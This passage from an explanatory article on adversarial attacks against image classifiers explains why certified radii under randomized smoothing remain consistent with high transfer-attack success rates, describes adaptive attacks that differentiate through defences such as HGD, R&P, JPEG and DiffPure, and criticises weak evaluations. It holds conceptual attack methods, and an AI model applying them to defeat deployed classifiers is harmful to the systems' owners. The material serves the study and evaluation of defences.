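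DA-TI-DIM also smooths its directions, which might help it against DiffPure. But Huang and colleagues did not test the attack against NRP, randomized smoothing or DiffPure, which appeared a year later, so readers cannot infer its success rate against these defences from the 94.6%.

DRA has the highest rate in the smoothing column, which corresponds to changing at least 81% of the correct labels. Here too, fine-tuning the surrogate worked better than averaging gradients on an ordinary surrogate.

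### Why the certificate still holds

Success rates of 69.4% and 85.7% are compatible with a proof that labels can't change, because the attacks move the image far outside the region that the proof covers.

The benchmark's colour images have 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 values. The budget allows each to change by 16/255, so the longest possible perturbation has a Euclidean length of

$$\frac{16}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 24.3.$$

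In practice, a certificate can't reach nearly that far, because the defender has to estimate $p$ by sampling. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can only be 99.9% confident that $p$ is above about 0.99993, which limits the radius to $3.8\,\sigma$. Even with $\sigma = 1$, noise as large as the whole range of pixel values, the radius is at most 3.8, the length of a change of 2.5 grey levels in every pixel.

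Certifying a radius of 24.3 with $\sigma = 1$ would require the other labels to have a combined probability of about $10^{-130}$, which no amount of sampling could confirm.

Real perturbations are usually shorter than the maximum because not every pixel value moves by the full 16, but they are still too long. If the sign at each pixel were chosen at random at each of ten steps of 1.6 grey levels, the perturbation would typically be 7.7 long, twice the generous limit of 3.8.

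The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, even if that label is wrong. Images that smoothing mislabels without an attack count as successes, though a certificate can hold for every one of them. To contradict a certificate, a transfer test would have to keep each perturbation inside that image's certified radius. In the earlier example, where the radius is 0.64, changing every value by one grey level would be too much, since that change has a length of 1.5.

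The smoothed classifier keeps nearly all its correct labels under MI-FGSM and loses most of them under DRA. Both results are consistent with the certificate, which does not establish whether a perturbation outside its radius will change the label.

### Attacks that ignore the defence

An ordinary transfer attack computes its gradients on an undefended surrogate and takes no account of what happens to the image afterwards. An adaptive attack includes the defence in the computation. If $D_r$ is a defence with random choices $r$, the adaptive attacker raises the expected loss after cleaning or randomising, using the gradient

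$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(f(D_r(x)), y)\right].$$

For a denoiser like HGD, the attacker can backpropagate through the classifier and the denoiser to the pixels. For R&P, the attacker averages gradients over random resizings. JPEG's rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Attacking DiffPure takes more compute because each gradient has to pass through many denoising steps, and the attacker must also average over the random noise.

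These attacks don't necessarily require the target's weights, because an attacker who knows which defence the target uses can put a copy of it in front of the surrogate. Xie and colleagues considered such an attacker but argued that fooling all 12,528 patterns at once was computationally impossible. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* repeats the argument. When the attacker used one fixed pattern and FGSM with a budget of 2, Inception-v3 with R&P labelled 63.8% of the images correctly, compared with 65.1% when the attacker did not know about the defence.

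An attacker doesn't need to try every pattern R&P can produce, because the error of an average depends on how many patterns the attacker samples, not on how many exist. DIM, which Xie's group published the following year, draws a new pattern at each step from almost the same range of sizes as R&P. DA-TI-DIM uses 360 noisy copies per image and resizes about half of them at random. All the attacks in the five-defence and nine-defence tests include DIM, so their results against R&P come from partly adaptive attacks, though nobody presented them that way.

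The other results come from attacks that were not designed around the defence. They are informative mainly when the attack succeeds, because an image that fools the defence proves a failure however the attacker found it, while an unsuccessful image shows only that one attack on one surrogate missed. The three best entries of 2017 did well against that year's attacks, but four years later DA-TI-DIM fooled them on 93.6% to 96.1% of images.

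DiffPure shows the same problem within a single benchmark. With the surrogate and budget fixed, its error is 13.3% under MI-FGSM and 88.9% under OPS. Testing with MI-FGSM alone would therefore make the defence look much more robust than it is. An adaptive attack could raise the error further, but the transfer results don't show by how much.

An attack labelled "white-box" may not take the defence into account. Liao and colleagues used the label for some of their attacks on HGD because the attacker had the gradients of the classifier behind it. They add in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the correct term, since the attacker ignored the denoiser. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes HGD as more robust to both white-box and black-box attacks, without that qualification.

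Tests on newer defences of these kinds are scarce. HGD, NRP, DiffPure and randomized smoothing all date from 2022 or earlier, so the 2026 benchmark measures recent attacks against older defences. Wang and colleagues list transfer against stronger defences as an open challenge. The 2025 survey also covers stochastic input transformations and approximate hardware, which protects a network by introducing small errors into its arithmetic. An adaptive attacker would have to average over these random changes too when they vary between runs.

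Huang and colleagues suggest two other approaches. One is to combine several networks trained to have dissimilar decision boundaries, so that fewer of them share the surrogate's weaknesses. The other is to add transferable adversarial examples to the training data, though they note that such examples are hard to generate quickly enough during training. At the default settings, their attack would need 360 gradients for every training image.
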